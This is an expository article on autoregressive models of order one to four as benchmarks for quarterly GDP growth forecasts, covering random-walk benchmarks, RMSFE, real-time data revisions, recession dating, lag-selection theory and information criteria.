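# Autoregressive models of order one to four as benchmarks for quarterly GDP forecasts, and how the best order changes with the state of the economy

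## Quarterly GDP growth, autoregressions and forecast errors

An autoregression is a statistical model that predicts a series from its own recent past. Economists fit small autoregressions, using one to four past quarters, to the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. They then judge more elaborate methods by whether they forecast better than these simple models. Many studies compare autoregressions with other kinds of model, but far fewer test whether two past quarters forecast better than one or four, or whether the best number changes when the economy goes into recession. The first kind of study can't answer these questions, because it may find that an autoregression with two past quarters beats every other method without having tested one with three.

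### Growth rates

Forecasters work with real GDP, from which statisticians have removed the effect of price changes. Write $Y_t$ for real GDP in quarter $t$. "Growth" can then mean any of these:

| Measure | Formula, in percent |
|---|---|
| Quarter-on-quarter | $100\,(Y_t/Y_{t-1}-1)$ |
| Annualised | $100\,[(Y_t/Y_{t-1})^4-1]$ |
| Year-on-year | $100\,(Y_t/Y_{t-4}-1)$ |

Annualised growth is how much GDP would grow over a year if the quarter's pace lasted for four quarters. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, gives the example of late 2003, when real GDP rose from 10,493.1 to 10,597.1 billion dollars, an increase of 1.0% on the quarter and 4.0% at an annual rate. Econometricians often use a shortcut with natural logarithms, $g_t = 400\,(\ln Y_t-\ln Y_{t-1})$, which gives 3.9% for the same quarter. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Time Series Regression and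 Forecasting* derives this shortcut from the fact that $\ln(1+x)$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is small.

American releases lead with the annualised growth rate and European ones with the quarterly rate, so the headline figures are not comparable. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area* (2026) put euro-area growth in the third quarter of 2026 (2026Q3) at 0.4% on the quarter and 1.3% on the year. US growth in the same quarter was 4.3% annualised, or about 1.1% on the quarter. Forecast errors are also about four times as large when growth is annualised.

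Year-on-year growth is close to the sum of the last four quarterly rates. For the euro area those were 0.2%, 0.0%, 0.6% and 0.4%, which add up to 1.2%. Two successive year-on-year rates share three of their four quarters, so they move together even if quarterly growth is uncorrelated from one quarter to the next. An autoregression fitted to year-on-year growth will therefore look much more persistent than one fitted to quarterly growth, and the number of lags in the two models is not comparable.

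Agencies also remove regular seasonal patterns from the data, a step called seasonal adjustment. BEA gives the example of jewellery sales, which always fall in January. Adjustment shows whether they fell by more or less than usual. US statisticians adjust the detailed components and then add them up, and BEA tests the total for any remaining seasonal pattern. Some researchers prefer raw data. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025), a doctoral thesis on Singapore's GDP, left the growth rate unadjusted and gave the models indicator variables for the quarters of the year. The choice matters for lag order because seasonal patterns in raw data repeat every four quarters, so a fourth lag may do well simply by tracking them.

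### Autoregressions of order one to four

An autoregression of order $p$, written AR($p$), sets growth this quarter equal to a constant, plus weighted growth in the last $p$ quarters, plus an error. The number $p$ is the lag order. The four models are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{AR(1):}\quad g_t &= \beta_0+\beta_1 g_{t-1}+u_t\\
\text{AR(2):}\quad g_t &= \beta_0+\beta_1 g_{t-1}+\beta_2 g_{t-2}+u_t\\
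\text{AR(3):}\quad g_t &= \beta_0+\beta_1 g_{t-1}+\beta_2 g_{t-2}+\beta_3 g_{t-3}+u_t\\
\text{AR(4):}\quad g_t &= \beta_0+\beta_1 g_{t-1}+\beta_2 g_{t-2}+\beta_3 g_{t-3}+\beta_4 g_{t-4}+u_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The weight on the latest quarter is $\beta_1$. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures what growth two quarters ago adds once the latest quarter is in the equation. $\beta_3$ and $\beta_4$ do the same for growth three and four quarters ago, so $\beta_4$ applies to the same quarter of the previous year. If growth keeps returning to a stable average, that average is $\mu=\beta_0/(1-\beta_1-\dots-\beta_p)$, not the constant $\beta_0$ itself. The error $u_t$ is the part of growth that past growth could not have predicted.

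Forecasters usually estimate the coefficients by least squares: they pick the values that make the sum of squared gaps between actual and fitted growth as small as possible. The textbook chapter *Autoregressions* does this for annualised US growth from 1962 to 2012 and obtains

$$
\hat g_t = 1.995+0.338\,g_{t-1}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\hat g_t = 1.632+0.278\,g_{t-1}+0.179\,g_{t-2}.
$$

Both equations imply average growth of about 3.0%. $\beta_1$ shrinks when the second lag is added because in the AR(1) it also captures some of the effect of the quarter before the latest one. Neither model fits closely. The AR(1) explains 11% of the variance of growth and the AR(2) 14%, and the typical in-sample error falls only from 3.16 to 3.13 percentage points.

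Autocorrelations, the correlations between growth and its own earlier values, show why the second lag gets weight. *Introduction to Time Series Regression and Forecasting* reports autocorrelations of 0.33, 0.26, 0.10 and 0.11 for US growth at lags of one to four quarters. In an AR(1), the correlation at two quarters must equal the square of the correlation at one, or 0.11, which is far below the 0.26 in the data. The chapter's AR(2), fitted to data up to 2017 with weights of 0.279 and 0.177, implies correlations of 0.34, 0.27, 0.14 and 0.09. These are close to the reported values, so a third or fourth lag has little left to explain, at least in this sample, though only a test on new quarters can settle the choice of order.

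A forecast takes one line of arithmetic. *Autoregressions* forecasts 2013Q1, the quarter after its sample ends. Growth had been 0.15% in 2012Q4 and, working back from the chapter's reported errors, about 2.75% in 2012Q3. The forecasts are

$$
\text{AR(1): } 1.995+0.338\times 0.15 = 2.05
$$

$$
\text{AR(2): } 1.632+0.278\times 0.15+0.179\times 2.75 = 2.17
$$

Growth was 1.1%, so both forecasts were about one percentage point too high. The AR(2) had a slightly larger error because healthy third-quarter growth raised its forecast.

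### Two forecasts called "the random walk"

Papers often report that a model "beats the random walk". For GDP the phrase has two common meanings, and they are close to opposites.

One is a random walk in the growth rate, $g_t=g_{t-1}+u_t$. The best forecast of next quarter's growth is then this quarter's growth, which is called the no-change forecast.

The other is a random walk with drift in the logarithm of GDP. The level of GDP wanders, but each step has the same expected size: $g_t=\mu+u_t$. The best forecast is average past growth, and the latest quarter is irrelevant. This is the constant-growth forecast, or an AR(0) in growth. (Without the drift, the forecast would be zero growth.)

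The AR(1) lies between them. Its forecast can be rewritten as

$$
\hat g_{t+1}=(1-\beta_1)\,\mu+\beta_1\,g_t ,
$$

a weighted average of the constant-growth forecast and the no-change forecast. With $\beta_1=0.338$, about two thirds of the weight goes to the long-run average and one third to the latest quarter. For 2013Q1 the no-change forecast was 0.15% and the constant-growth forecast about 3.0%, against 2.05% from the AR(1). One "random walk" missed by 1.0 point and the other by 1.9, so a rival model that missed by 1.5 would have beaten one and lost to the other. The label alone does not settle which is meant. Attolico, for instance, lists a "naïve Random Walk" among the benchmarks, which could be either.

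### Scoring forecasts

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. It differs from the residual of a fitted equation, because least squares has already used the outcome to make the residual small. An out-of-sample forecast avoids this by using a model fitted only to data from before the quarter in question. The usual summary over $n$ such forecasts is the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE):

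$$
\text{RMSFE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(g_t-\hat g_{t|t-1}\right)^2}
$$

where $\hat g_{t|t-1}$ is the forecast for quarter $t$ made with data up to quarter $t-1$. Dividing by a benchmark's score gives the relative RMSFE:

$$
\text{relative RMSFE}=\frac{\text{RMSFE of the model}}{\text{RMSFE of the benchmark}}
$$

A model was more accurate than the benchmark if the ratio of its RMSFE to the benchmark's is below one. A ratio of 0.90 means the model's RMSFE was 10% lower. Because the units cancel, ratios from studies of annualised growth can be compared with ratios from studies of quarterly growth.

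This example uses the two equations fitted to 1962–2012 to forecast the four quarters of 2017, with growth rates from *Introduction to Time Series Regression and Forecasting*. Growth was 2.74% in the third quarter of 2016 and 1.74% in the fourth.

| Quarter | Actual growth | No-change | Constant-growth | AR(1) | AR(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017Q1 | 1.23 | 1.74 | 3.00 | 2.58 | 2.61 |
| 2017Q2 | 3.01 | 1.23 | 3.00 | 2.41 | 2.29 |
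| 2017Q3 | 3.11 | 3.01 | 3.00 | 3.01 | 2.69 |
| 2017Q4 | 2.50 | 3.11 | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.04 |
| **RMSFE** | | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| **Relative to no-change** | | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| **Relative to AR(1)** | | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

The AR(1)'s errors are −1.35, 0.60, 0.10 and −0.55. Their squares average 0.62, and the square root of that is 0.79. The first quarter accounts for about 73% of the sum of squares. Because the errors are squared, one bad quarter can decide a ranking, and four quarters are far too few to rank models. The year was also calm, with errors well below the 3.16 points typical of the previous half-century.

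In a proper study, the forecaster would re-estimate the model before each new forecast, using either all the data so far (an expanding window) or a fixed number of the latest quarters (a rolling window). Attolico trained the models on an expanding window that first ended in 2016Q4, forecast one quarter ahead, and added that quarter to the data before making the next forecast.

### Real-time data

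The 2017 example is out-of-sample, but no forecaster could have produced it at the time, because its growth rates come from a single file compiled after the year ended. BEA publishes an advance estimate of GDP about 30 days after a quarter ends, a second estimate at about 60 days and a third at about 90 (BEA, 2026). It then revises the figures every autumn, and more thoroughly about every five years. After the government shutdown of autumn 2025, it cancelled the advance estimate for 2025Q3 and scheduled the first figure for 23 December, twelve weeks after the quarter ended (BEA, 2025). A forecaster in the opening weeks of a quarter therefore does not yet have the previous quarter's growth rate, which is the model's first lag, and must forecast it before forecasting the current quarter.

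Revisions are large relative to the growth rates being forecast. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) shows growth in 2025Q4 revised from 1.4% to 0.7% and then to 0.5%. By November 2026 the figure was 0.2%, according to the chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, found that the revision to real growth between the advance and latest estimates averaged 1.21 percentage points in absolute terms from 1999 to 2022. Upward and downward revisions cancelled out almost exactly, so a forecaster could not have corrected for them by adding a constant.

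A revision to growth in the latest quarter changes the forecast for the next one. On 25 November 2026, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised its estimate of growth for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. The no-change forecast for the following quarter therefore rose by 0.9 points, while the forecast from an AR(1) with the coefficient above would have risen by 0.3 points.

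Real-time data are the figures that were available on the day of the forecast. A study that uses them keeps every published version, or vintage, of the GDP series and fits each forecasting model to the latest vintage available at the time. Using today's revised series instead would give the models lagged values that forecasters did not have. The researcher must also choose which vintage counts as the outcome, since a forecast can be close to the first estimate of growth but a percentage point away from the revised one.

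### Dating recessions

Researchers need dates for recessions and expansions to test whether the best lag order changes with the state of the economy. For the United States, they mostly use dates from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation whose committee identifies the months in which economic activity peaked and bottomed out. A recession runs from the month after a peak through the trough, and all other months are expansion. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee weighs depth, spread and duration against each other, so it classed the slump of early 2020 as a recession even though it lasted only two months, because it was so deep and widespread.

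The NBER's business cycle dating committee identifies recessions using employment, personal income, spending, sales and industrial production as well as GDP. It does not use the definition common in newspapers, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, and the 2001 recession did not meet that definition. The committee dates peaks and troughs by month and, in a separate decision, by quarter. The two dates can disagree, as they did for the last peak, which was February 2020 by month but 2019Q4 by quarter. Anyone sorting quarterly forecast errors into recession and expansion therefore has to say which recession dates they used.

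The NBER committee announces turning points late because it waits until it is confident that it will not have to change the dates. Its announcements have followed the turning points by four to 21 months. It announced the July 1990 peak in April 1991, a month after the recession had ended, the March 2001 peak in the recession's final month, and the February 2020 peak in June, after the trough. Of the six peaks it has announced since 1980, only those of July 1981 (announced in January 1982) and December 2007 (announced in December 2008) became known with at least six months of the recession left. NBER dates are fine for scoring old forecasts by regime, but a forecaster who waited for the committee's announcement before switching to a different lag order would usually have switched too late.

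### What a benchmark is for

An AR(2) needs only three coefficients and one data series. Attolico used about seventy variables and nine machine-learning methods to estimate Singapore's growth, and compared the results with a random walk, an AR(3) and a dynamic factor model, which condenses many series into a few common movements. Without such a comparison, an RMSFE of two points is hard to interpret, because it could come from a good model in a turbulent period or a poor one in a quiet period. The relative RMSFE, which divides a model's RMSFE by that of an autoregression over the same quarters, measures how much the larger model improves on forecasts from past GDP alone.

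If the rival model uses monthly data from inside the quarter and the autoregression uses only last quarter's GDP, the ratio of their forecast errors combines the effect of fresher data with the effect of a better method. A weak benchmark also makes any rival look better. Comparing a new method with an AR(3) in a period when an AR(1) would have forecast better credits the new method with a gain that dropping two lags would also have produced.

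## What theory says about random walks and extra lags

An AR(1) forecast is a weighted average of the no-change forecast and the constant-growth forecast, so with the right weight it can't do worse than either. How much better it does depends only on the correlation between growth in one quarter and growth in the next.

### No change, constant growth and one lag

Suppose growth is stationary, meaning that its average, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. To keep the algebra short, write growth as a deviation from its average, $x_t=g_t-\mu$, in units that make its variance 1, and let $r$ be its first autocorrelation. A forecast that uses only the average and the latest quarter then has the form $b\,x_t$, and its mean squared error is

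$$
E(x_{t+1}-b\,x_t)^2=1-2br+b^2=(1-r^2)+(b-r)^2 .
$$

No choice of $b$ can remove the $1-r^2$ term. The other term, $(b-r)^2$, is the extra error from using a weight other than $r$. Setting $b=1$ gives the no-change forecast, and setting $b=0$ gives the constant-growth forecast.

| Forecast | Weight $b$ | Mean squared error | Penalty | RMSFE if $r=0.34$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | 1 | $2(1-r)$ | $(1-r)^2$ | 1.15 |
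| Constant-growth | 0 | $1$ | $r^2$ | 1.00 |
| Best one-lag | $r$ | $1-r^2$ | 0 | 0.94 |

If $r$ is the correlation between growth in one quarter and the next, the one-lag forecast's mean squared error is lower than the no-change forecast's by $(1-r)^2$ times the variance of growth, so the one-lag forecast is never worse. The no-change forecast's mean squared error is $2(1-r)$ times that variance, so it beats the plain average only if $r$ exceeds 0.5. For quarterly US growth $r$ is about 0.34, which makes the no-change forecast the worst of the three. The AR(1) in *Autoregressions* had a typical error of 3.16 percentage points of annualised growth, which implies errors of about 3.4 points for the plain average and 3.9 for no-change.

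The ratio of the one-lag forecast's RMSFE to that of the no-change forecast simplifies to $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$, which is 0.82 at $r=0.34$. A new model whose RMSFE is 15% below that of the no-change forecast would therefore still be less accurate than a regression on last quarter's growth.

Weather forecasters worked this out long before most economists compared forecasts. They call the long-run average "climatology" and the no-change forecast "persistence". Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, noted that meteorologists had known for more than 30 years when each one is more accurate, and that the best combination of the two is more accurate than either. The result had made little difference to how they scored forecasts. Murphy pointed out that using the combination as the standard would make many operational forecasts look less skilful.

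The formulas use the true average and the true $r$, which a forecaster has to estimate. Estimation error hardly matters for GDP growth, because the penalty on no-change is so large (0.44 at $r=0.34$) that a fitted AR(1) beats it with only a few years of data. It matters a lot when a series is very persistent, because the penalty at $r=0.95$ is only 0.0025. By the rough estimation-cost formula below, a forecaster would then need about 80 observations before the fitted AR(1) beat no-change. No-change also does better when average growth has just shifted, because it reflects the new average at once.

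### When another lag pays

The usefulness of an extra lag depends on its partial autocorrelation. At lag $p$ this is the correlation between growth now and growth $p$ quarters ago, after removing from both whatever the quarters in between can predict. It equals the last coefficient of the best-fitting AR($p$). Write it $\alpha_p$, and write $v_p$ for the error variance of the best forecast with $p$ lags. Then

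$$
v_p=v_{p-1}\,(1-\alpha_p^2),
$$

so the new lag removes a share $\alpha_p^2$ of the remaining error variance. For lag two the calculation is short:

$$
\alpha_2=\frac{\rho_2-\rho_1^2}{1-\rho_1^2}=\frac{0.26-0.33^2}{1-0.33^2}=0.17,
$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the US autocorrelations reported earlier. Continuing with the reported values at lags three and four gives partial autocorrelations of −0.03 and 0.05. The second lag removes 2.9% of the error variance left by the AR(1). The third removes 0.1% and the fourth 0.3%.

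Extra lags harm forecasts only because forecasters don't know the coefficients and must estimate them from limited data. *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion* (2025) computes the expected squared error for several autoregressive processes and finds that, without this estimation problem, the error stays the same once the fitted order reaches the true one.

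Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes*, put a price on that. They considered a stationary series that depends on infinitely many of its own lags and a forecaster who fits only $k$ of them to $N$ observations. In large samples, the mean squared error exceeds the unavoidable noise variance $\sigma^2$ by about

$$
\frac{k}{N}\,\sigma^2+\text{misfit}(k).
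$$

As the order $k$ rises, the error from omitted lags falls, while each fitted lag adds $\sigma^2/N$ to the mean squared forecast error. Earlier theory derived this result for forecasts of an independent copy of the series, but GDP forecasters have only one series. Ing and Wei proved it for forecasts of the next value of the same series used for estimation, assuming that series is stationary. In a random walk, which is not stationary, the excess error for the same series is less than a sixth of that for an independent copy.

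With $T$ quarters of data, then, an extra lag removes a share $\alpha_p^2$ of the error variance and costs a share of about $1/T$. It pays if

$$
|\alpha_p|>\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} .
$$

The threshold is 0.10 in a sample of 100 quarters and 0.16 in a sample of 40. The second US lag, at 0.17, exceeds it once the sample is longer than about 35 quarters. The third would exceed it only with about 1,000 quarters, or 250 years, of data. Adding the third and fourth lags together would require about 130 years of data.

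The next table applies this to the US autocorrelations, treating them as exact and again setting the variance of growth to 1. The expected RMSFE is $\sqrt{v_p\,(1+(p+1)/T)}$, where the 1 added to $p$ accounts for estimating the constant. The approximation is rough for the shortest samples.

| Quarters of data | Threshold for $\lvert\alpha_p\rvert$ | No-change | Constant-growth | AR(1) | AR(2) | AR(3) | AR(4) |
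|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 1.158 | 1.025 | **0.990** | 0.998 | 1.019 | 1.038 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 1.158 | 1.012 | 0.967 | **0.965** | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.158 | 1.005 | 0.953 | **0.944** | 0.948 | 0.951 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 1.158 | 1.002 | 0.949 | **0.937** | 0.939 | 0.940 |
| Known coefficients | 0 | 1.158 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.930 | 0.930 | **0.929** |

The best order rises from one to two to four as the sample grows, even though the economy has not changed. Two studies of the same country can therefore find different best orders because one used a 20-quarter rolling window and the other used all the data since 1960.

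The differences between orders are also tiny. With 100 quarters, the AR(2) has an RMSFE 1% below that of the AR(1) and 18% below that of the no-change forecast, so it should be easy to show that an autoregression beats no-change but very hard to show that two lags beat one. The autocorrelations are uncertain too. An estimate from 200 quarters has a standard error of about 0.07, so the true partial autocorrelation at lag four could well be 0.15, enough to justify the lag.

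### Testing a lag before using it

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, reached nearly the same threshold from ordinary regression. They compared a model with two explanatory variables to a model that drops the second. Their measure of the second variable's strength is its non-centrality $\psi$, roughly the t-statistic it would have on average in samples of that size. The mean squared forecast errors (MSFE) are

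$$
\text{MSFE}_{\text{keep}}=\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{3}{T}\right),\qquad
\text{MSFE}_{\text{drop}}=\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{\psi^2}{T}\right)\left(1+\frac{2}{T}\right).
$$

Dropping the variable is better if $\psi^2\le T/(T+2)$, and this bound is practically 1 in any usable sample. The correlation between the two variables matters only through its effect on $\psi$. For a lag of growth, $\psi^2=T\alpha_p^2/(1-\alpha_p^2)$, so keeping the lag when $\psi$ exceeds 1 is again the rule $\alpha_p^2>1/T$, up to a negligible correction.

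A forecaster can't observe $\psi$, only the t-statistic in the sample. The squared t-statistic averages $1+\psi^2$, which is 2 at the break-even point. Castle and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a variable if its squared t-statistic exceeds 2, which means a t-statistic above 1.41 in absolute value. This is a test at the 16% significance level, much looser than the usual 5%, and it matches the penalty in AIC, a common information criterion. In *Autoregressions*, the second lag of US growth has a t-statistic of 2.24 and passes both tests, while a lag with a t-statistic of 1.6 would pass only the looser one.

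The published version of *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* reports that, with 50 observations, dropping a useless variable lowers the mean squared error by 1.9%, but dropping one with $\psi=2$ raises it by 6%, and one with $\psi=4$ by 30%. Testing at the 16% level limits the loss at $\psi=2$ to 1.6%, against 2.7% at the 5% level. A forecaster who is unsure about a lag should therefore lean towards keeping it, but not too far, because three useless lags add three times as much to the error as one.

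This derivation assumes that the explanatory variables do not respond to past values of the series being forecast. Lagged growth violates this assumption because it is itself a past value of the series. Ing and Wei's result covers autoregressions directly, but only in large samples, so its agreement with the derivation is more reassuring for samples of 100 quarters than for samples of 30.

A forecaster can also avoid the choice by averaging. Clark and McCracken (2008), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, studied cases where the larger model is true but its extra coefficients are small. Let $s$ be the signal-to-noise ratio, which for one extra lag is the same quantity as $\psi^2$. The best weight on the smaller model is then

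$$
w=\frac{1}{1+s}.
$$

At $s=1$ the two models are equally accurate, and a simple average of their forecasts halves the excess error of either. For the second lag of US growth, the formula gives the AR(1) a weight of 46% with 40 quarters of data, 25% with 100 and 14% with 200. Clark and McCracken found that the gains from averaging were modest but very consistent, and that equal weights achieved most of them.

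Their work also shows why the best order for forecasting need not be the true one. In earlier simulations, they generated inflation from a model that included the output gap, the distance between GDP and its sustainable level. A plain autoregression often forecast the simulated inflation at least as well as the true model did. Similarly, if an AR(1) beats an AR(2) in 40 quarters of GDP data, that is poor evidence that the coefficient on the second lag is zero.

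### Recessions and the threshold

All these results assume that the coefficients stay the same between the quarters used for fitting and the quarter being forecast. Castle and colleagues found that their rule still held in several settings with structural breaks, but they warned that irrelevant variables do more harm if the averages of those variables shift.

If growth has different autocorrelations in recessions and expansions, each regime has its own partial autocorrelations and possibly its own best order. But recessions are short, which leaves few quarters for fitting a separate model. With 20 recession quarters, a lag is worth adding only if its partial autocorrelation is above 0.22, compared with 0.07 for 180 expansion quarters. The recession model should therefore often have fewer lags, even if longer lags matter equally in both regimes.

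Higher volatility scales the benefit of an extra lag and the estimation error it adds by the same proportion, so it doesn't move the threshold by itself, but it makes the choice of lags matter more. With a coefficient of 0.18, the second lag changes the forecast by 0.18 points if growth two quarters ago was one point away from the value implied by the latest quarter, and by 1.8 points if it was ten points away. Most of the difference between an AR(1) and an AR(2) will therefore come from the few quarters that follow extreme ones.

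### Year-on-year and unadjusted growth

If quarterly growth is pure noise, the best forecast is its average, the best lag order is zero, and the no-change forecast has an RMSFE 41% higher than the constant-growth forecast.

Year-on-year rates in the same economy are persistent because they are overlapping four-quarter sums. The share of quarters that two rates have in common gives their correlation: 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 at lags of one, two and three quarters, and zero after that. With $r=0.75$, no-change easily beats constant growth:

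| Forecast of year-on-year growth | RMSFE (standard deviation = 1) |
|---|---|
| Constant-growth | 1.00 |
| No-change | 0.71 |
| AR(1) | 0.66 |
| AR(4) | 0.63 |
| Three known quarters plus average quarterly growth | 0.50 |

Year-on-year growth is the sum of the last four quarters' growth, so it stays the same only if the quarter entering the sum equals the one leaving it. A no-change forecast therefore predicts that next quarter's growth will repeat that of the same quarter a year earlier. If quarterly growth is noise, that is a bad prediction, and the forecast looks good only because three of the four quarters are already known.

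Longer lags also look useful. The partial autocorrelations at lags two, three and four are −0.14, −0.17 and −0.20, all larger in magnitude than the threshold for 100 quarters. A researcher comparing orders one to four would therefore choose four, even though the series' quarterly changes are unpredictable. Even the AR(4) is a weak benchmark, since a rival forecast could beat it by 21% just by predicting the new quarter and adding the three known ones.

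*Nowcasting Madagascar's real GDP using machine learning algorithms* (Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana, 2023) used a benchmark of this type, an AR(4) in year-on-year growth. The data began in 2007, and the first training period ended in 2018. The year-on-year calculation and the four lags each use up four quarters, which leaves 40 for fitting the autoregression. Machine-learning models with ten economic indicators had smaller errors than the AR(4). Madagascar's quarterly growth is presumably not pure noise, but without a benchmark built from quarterly growth, it is hard to tell how much of that gain came from the indicators and how much from the weakness of the AR(4).

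Researchers have a good reason to use year-on-year growth, because it removes any seasonal pattern that is the same every year. Unadjusted quarterly growth keeps that pattern. Suppose growth is low in every first quarter and equal on average in the other three, this pattern accounts for half the variance, and the rest is noise. The autocorrelations are then −0.17 at lags one to three and 0.50 at lag four. The fourth lag has a partial autocorrelation of 0.43, and adding it to an AR(3) cuts the RMSFE by about 10%. Indicator variables for the quarters would do better, with an RMSFE of 0.71 against 0.85 for the AR(4), and adding lags to them would not improve the forecast.

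### Growth or levels

Every model so far forecasts growth from past growth and leaves out the level of GDP. That is a problem if GDP tends to return to a fixed trend line after a recession, because a deep fall should then bring faster growth later. If part of the fall is permanent, GDP will not fully catch up, and economists say it has a unit root. The random walk with drift is the simplest model with a unit root.

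Nelson and Plosser (1982) started the modern debate with *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*. They studied annual series of 60 to 120 years and could not reject a unit root in many of them, though this does not prove that one exists. *On the Existence and Interpretation of the "Unit Root" in U.S. GNP* used revised estimates of output per person over a century and rejected the random walk in favour of a return to a linear trend, though shocks after the Second World War looked much more lasting. *Unit Roots in Macroeconomic Time Series* concluded that existing data are not enough to determine accurately how much of the movement in US output is permanent.

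The stakes for a one-quarter forecast are easy to work out in a simple case. Let $z_t$ be the percentage gap between GDP and its trend, and suppose a share $\phi$ of the gap survives each quarter. If trend growth is $\delta$ percent a quarter, then next quarter's growth in percent is

$$
\delta-(1-\phi)\,z_t+e_{t+1}.
$$

With $\phi=0.95$ and GDP 4% below trend, catching up adds 0.2 points to next quarter's growth, or 0.8 points annualised. A constant-growth forecast misses this, and its error variance is higher by a share $(1-\phi)/(1+\phi)$, about 2.6%. That is close to the gain from adding the second lag in US data. The omission matters more over two years, when about a third of the gap closes. With a unit root, $\phi=1$ and the constant-growth forecast has no extra error.

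Modelling the level has its own drawbacks. The forecaster must estimate the trend and how quickly GDP returns to it, and the trend may change. Stock and Watson's *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series* places a turning point in the early 1970s, between the fast growth of the 1960s and the slower growth of the 1970s and 1980s. A model with a single linear trend would have kept predicting a recovery to the old path.

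An AR(2) in growth is an AR(3) in log GDP with coefficients that sum to one, so researchers who select three lags in levels may have chosen the same dynamics as those who select two in growth. *Unit Roots in Macroeconomic Time Series* suggests that the choice between levels and growth may matter little if the regression includes enough lags to leave no autocorrelation in its errors.

Diebold and Kilian (2000), in *Unit Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, compared three strategies for an AR(1) around a trend: always model growth, always model the level, or test for a unit root and use the result to choose between them. Testing first routinely gave more accurate forecasts than always modeling growth. It was likely to improve on always modeling the level only under certain conditions, and that comparison varied with sample size, persistence and forecast horizon.

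## Choosing the lag order by out-of-sample error

An extra lag improves forecasts if its partial autocorrelation exceeds about $1/\sqrt{T}$, but nobody knows the true value. A forecaster can instead make out-of-sample forecasts of past quarters with all four autoregressions and keep the order with the smallest RMSFE. Econometricians call these forecasts pseudo-out-of-sample because the researcher already knows the outcomes.

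### The procedure

1. Fix the target (say, annualised quarterly growth), the horizon $h$ in quarters, and the data vintage.
2. Choose a first estimation window, such as the first 80 quarters.
3. Fit AR(1), AR(2), AR(3) and AR(4) to the same quarters of that window.
4. Forecast growth $h$ quarters after the window ends, and record the four errors.
5. Move the end of the window forward by one quarter. Keep the oldest quarter (expanding window) or drop it (rolling window). Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the data run out.
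6. Compute each order's RMSFE over the same set of forecast quarters.
7. Choose the order with the smallest RMSFE, refit it on the latest window and forecast the future.

Every choice in the first five steps can change which lag order is selected. Using year-on-year growth instead of quarterly growth leads to longer lags, for the mechanical reasons given earlier. With real-time data, the forecaster must also load a new vintage at each pass through step 5. If there are 160 quarters of data, a first window of 40 quarters leaves 120 forecasts to score, but the early ones come from noisy coefficients, which put the longer models at a disadvantage. A first window of 120 quarters gives steadier coefficients but leaves only 40 forecasts.

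Because a rolling window has a fixed length, the estimation error added by each lag does not shrink as more data become available. According to the earlier calculation for US growth, the AR(1) should have the smallest RMSFE with 20 quarters of data and the AR(2) with 100. A researcher who selects the order on 20-quarter windows and then forecasts with all the data since 1960 therefore overstates how much estimation error the second lag adds to those forecasts.

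*Introduction to Time Series Regression and Forecasting* applies the procedure to an AR(2) and to a model that adds two lags of the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. It estimates both models on an expanding window of data starting in 1962 and forecasts 2007Q1 to 2017Q3. Adding the term spread lowers the typical error in the full sample from 3.02 to 2.98 percentage points, but raises the RMSFE over the 43 out-of-sample quarters from 2.55 to 2.75. Those quarters include the financial crisis, so the result may not hold in other periods.

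### AIC, BIC and final prediction error

An information criterion needs only one fit per order. Let $\hat\sigma_p^2$ be the average squared residual from an AR($p$) fitted to $T$ quarters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), the Bayesian information criterion (BIC, also called the Schwarz criterion) and the final prediction error (FPE) are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{AIC}(p)&=\ln\hat\sigma_p^2+\frac{2(p+1)}{T},\\
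\text{BIC}(p)&=\ln\hat\sigma_p^2+\frac{(p+1)\ln T}{T},\\
\text{FPE}(p)&=\hat\sigma_p^2\,\frac{T+p+1}{T-p-1}.
\end{aligned}
$$

With each criterion, the forecaster picks the order with the lowest value. FPE estimates the mean squared forecast error, including the error from estimating $p+1$ coefficients. Its logarithm is almost exactly AIC, because $\ln\frac{T+p+1}{T-p-1}\approx\frac{2(p+1)}{T}$. With 100 quarters and two lags, the two sides are 0.06002 and 0.06000, so AIC and FPE will nearly always give the same order.

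Adding a lag lowers the AIC if the lag's squared t-statistic exceeds about 2, as noted earlier. It lowers the BIC if the squared t-statistic exceeds about $\ln T$, which means a t-statistic above 1.92 in absolute value with 40 quarters, 2.15 with 100 and 2.30 with 200.

*Lag Length Selection Using Information Criteria*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, computes BIC for US GDP growth. The AIC and FPE values below are converted from its figures, using a sample of about 200 quarters. The last column is the square root of FPE, in percentage points of annualised growth.

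| Order | BIC | AIC | √FPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4394 | 2.42 | 3.36 |
| 1 | 2.3486 | 2.32 | 3.18 |
| 2 | **2.3475** | **2.30** | **3.16** |
| 3 | 2.3774 | 2.31 | 3.18 |
| 4 | 2.4034 | 2.32 | 3.19 |

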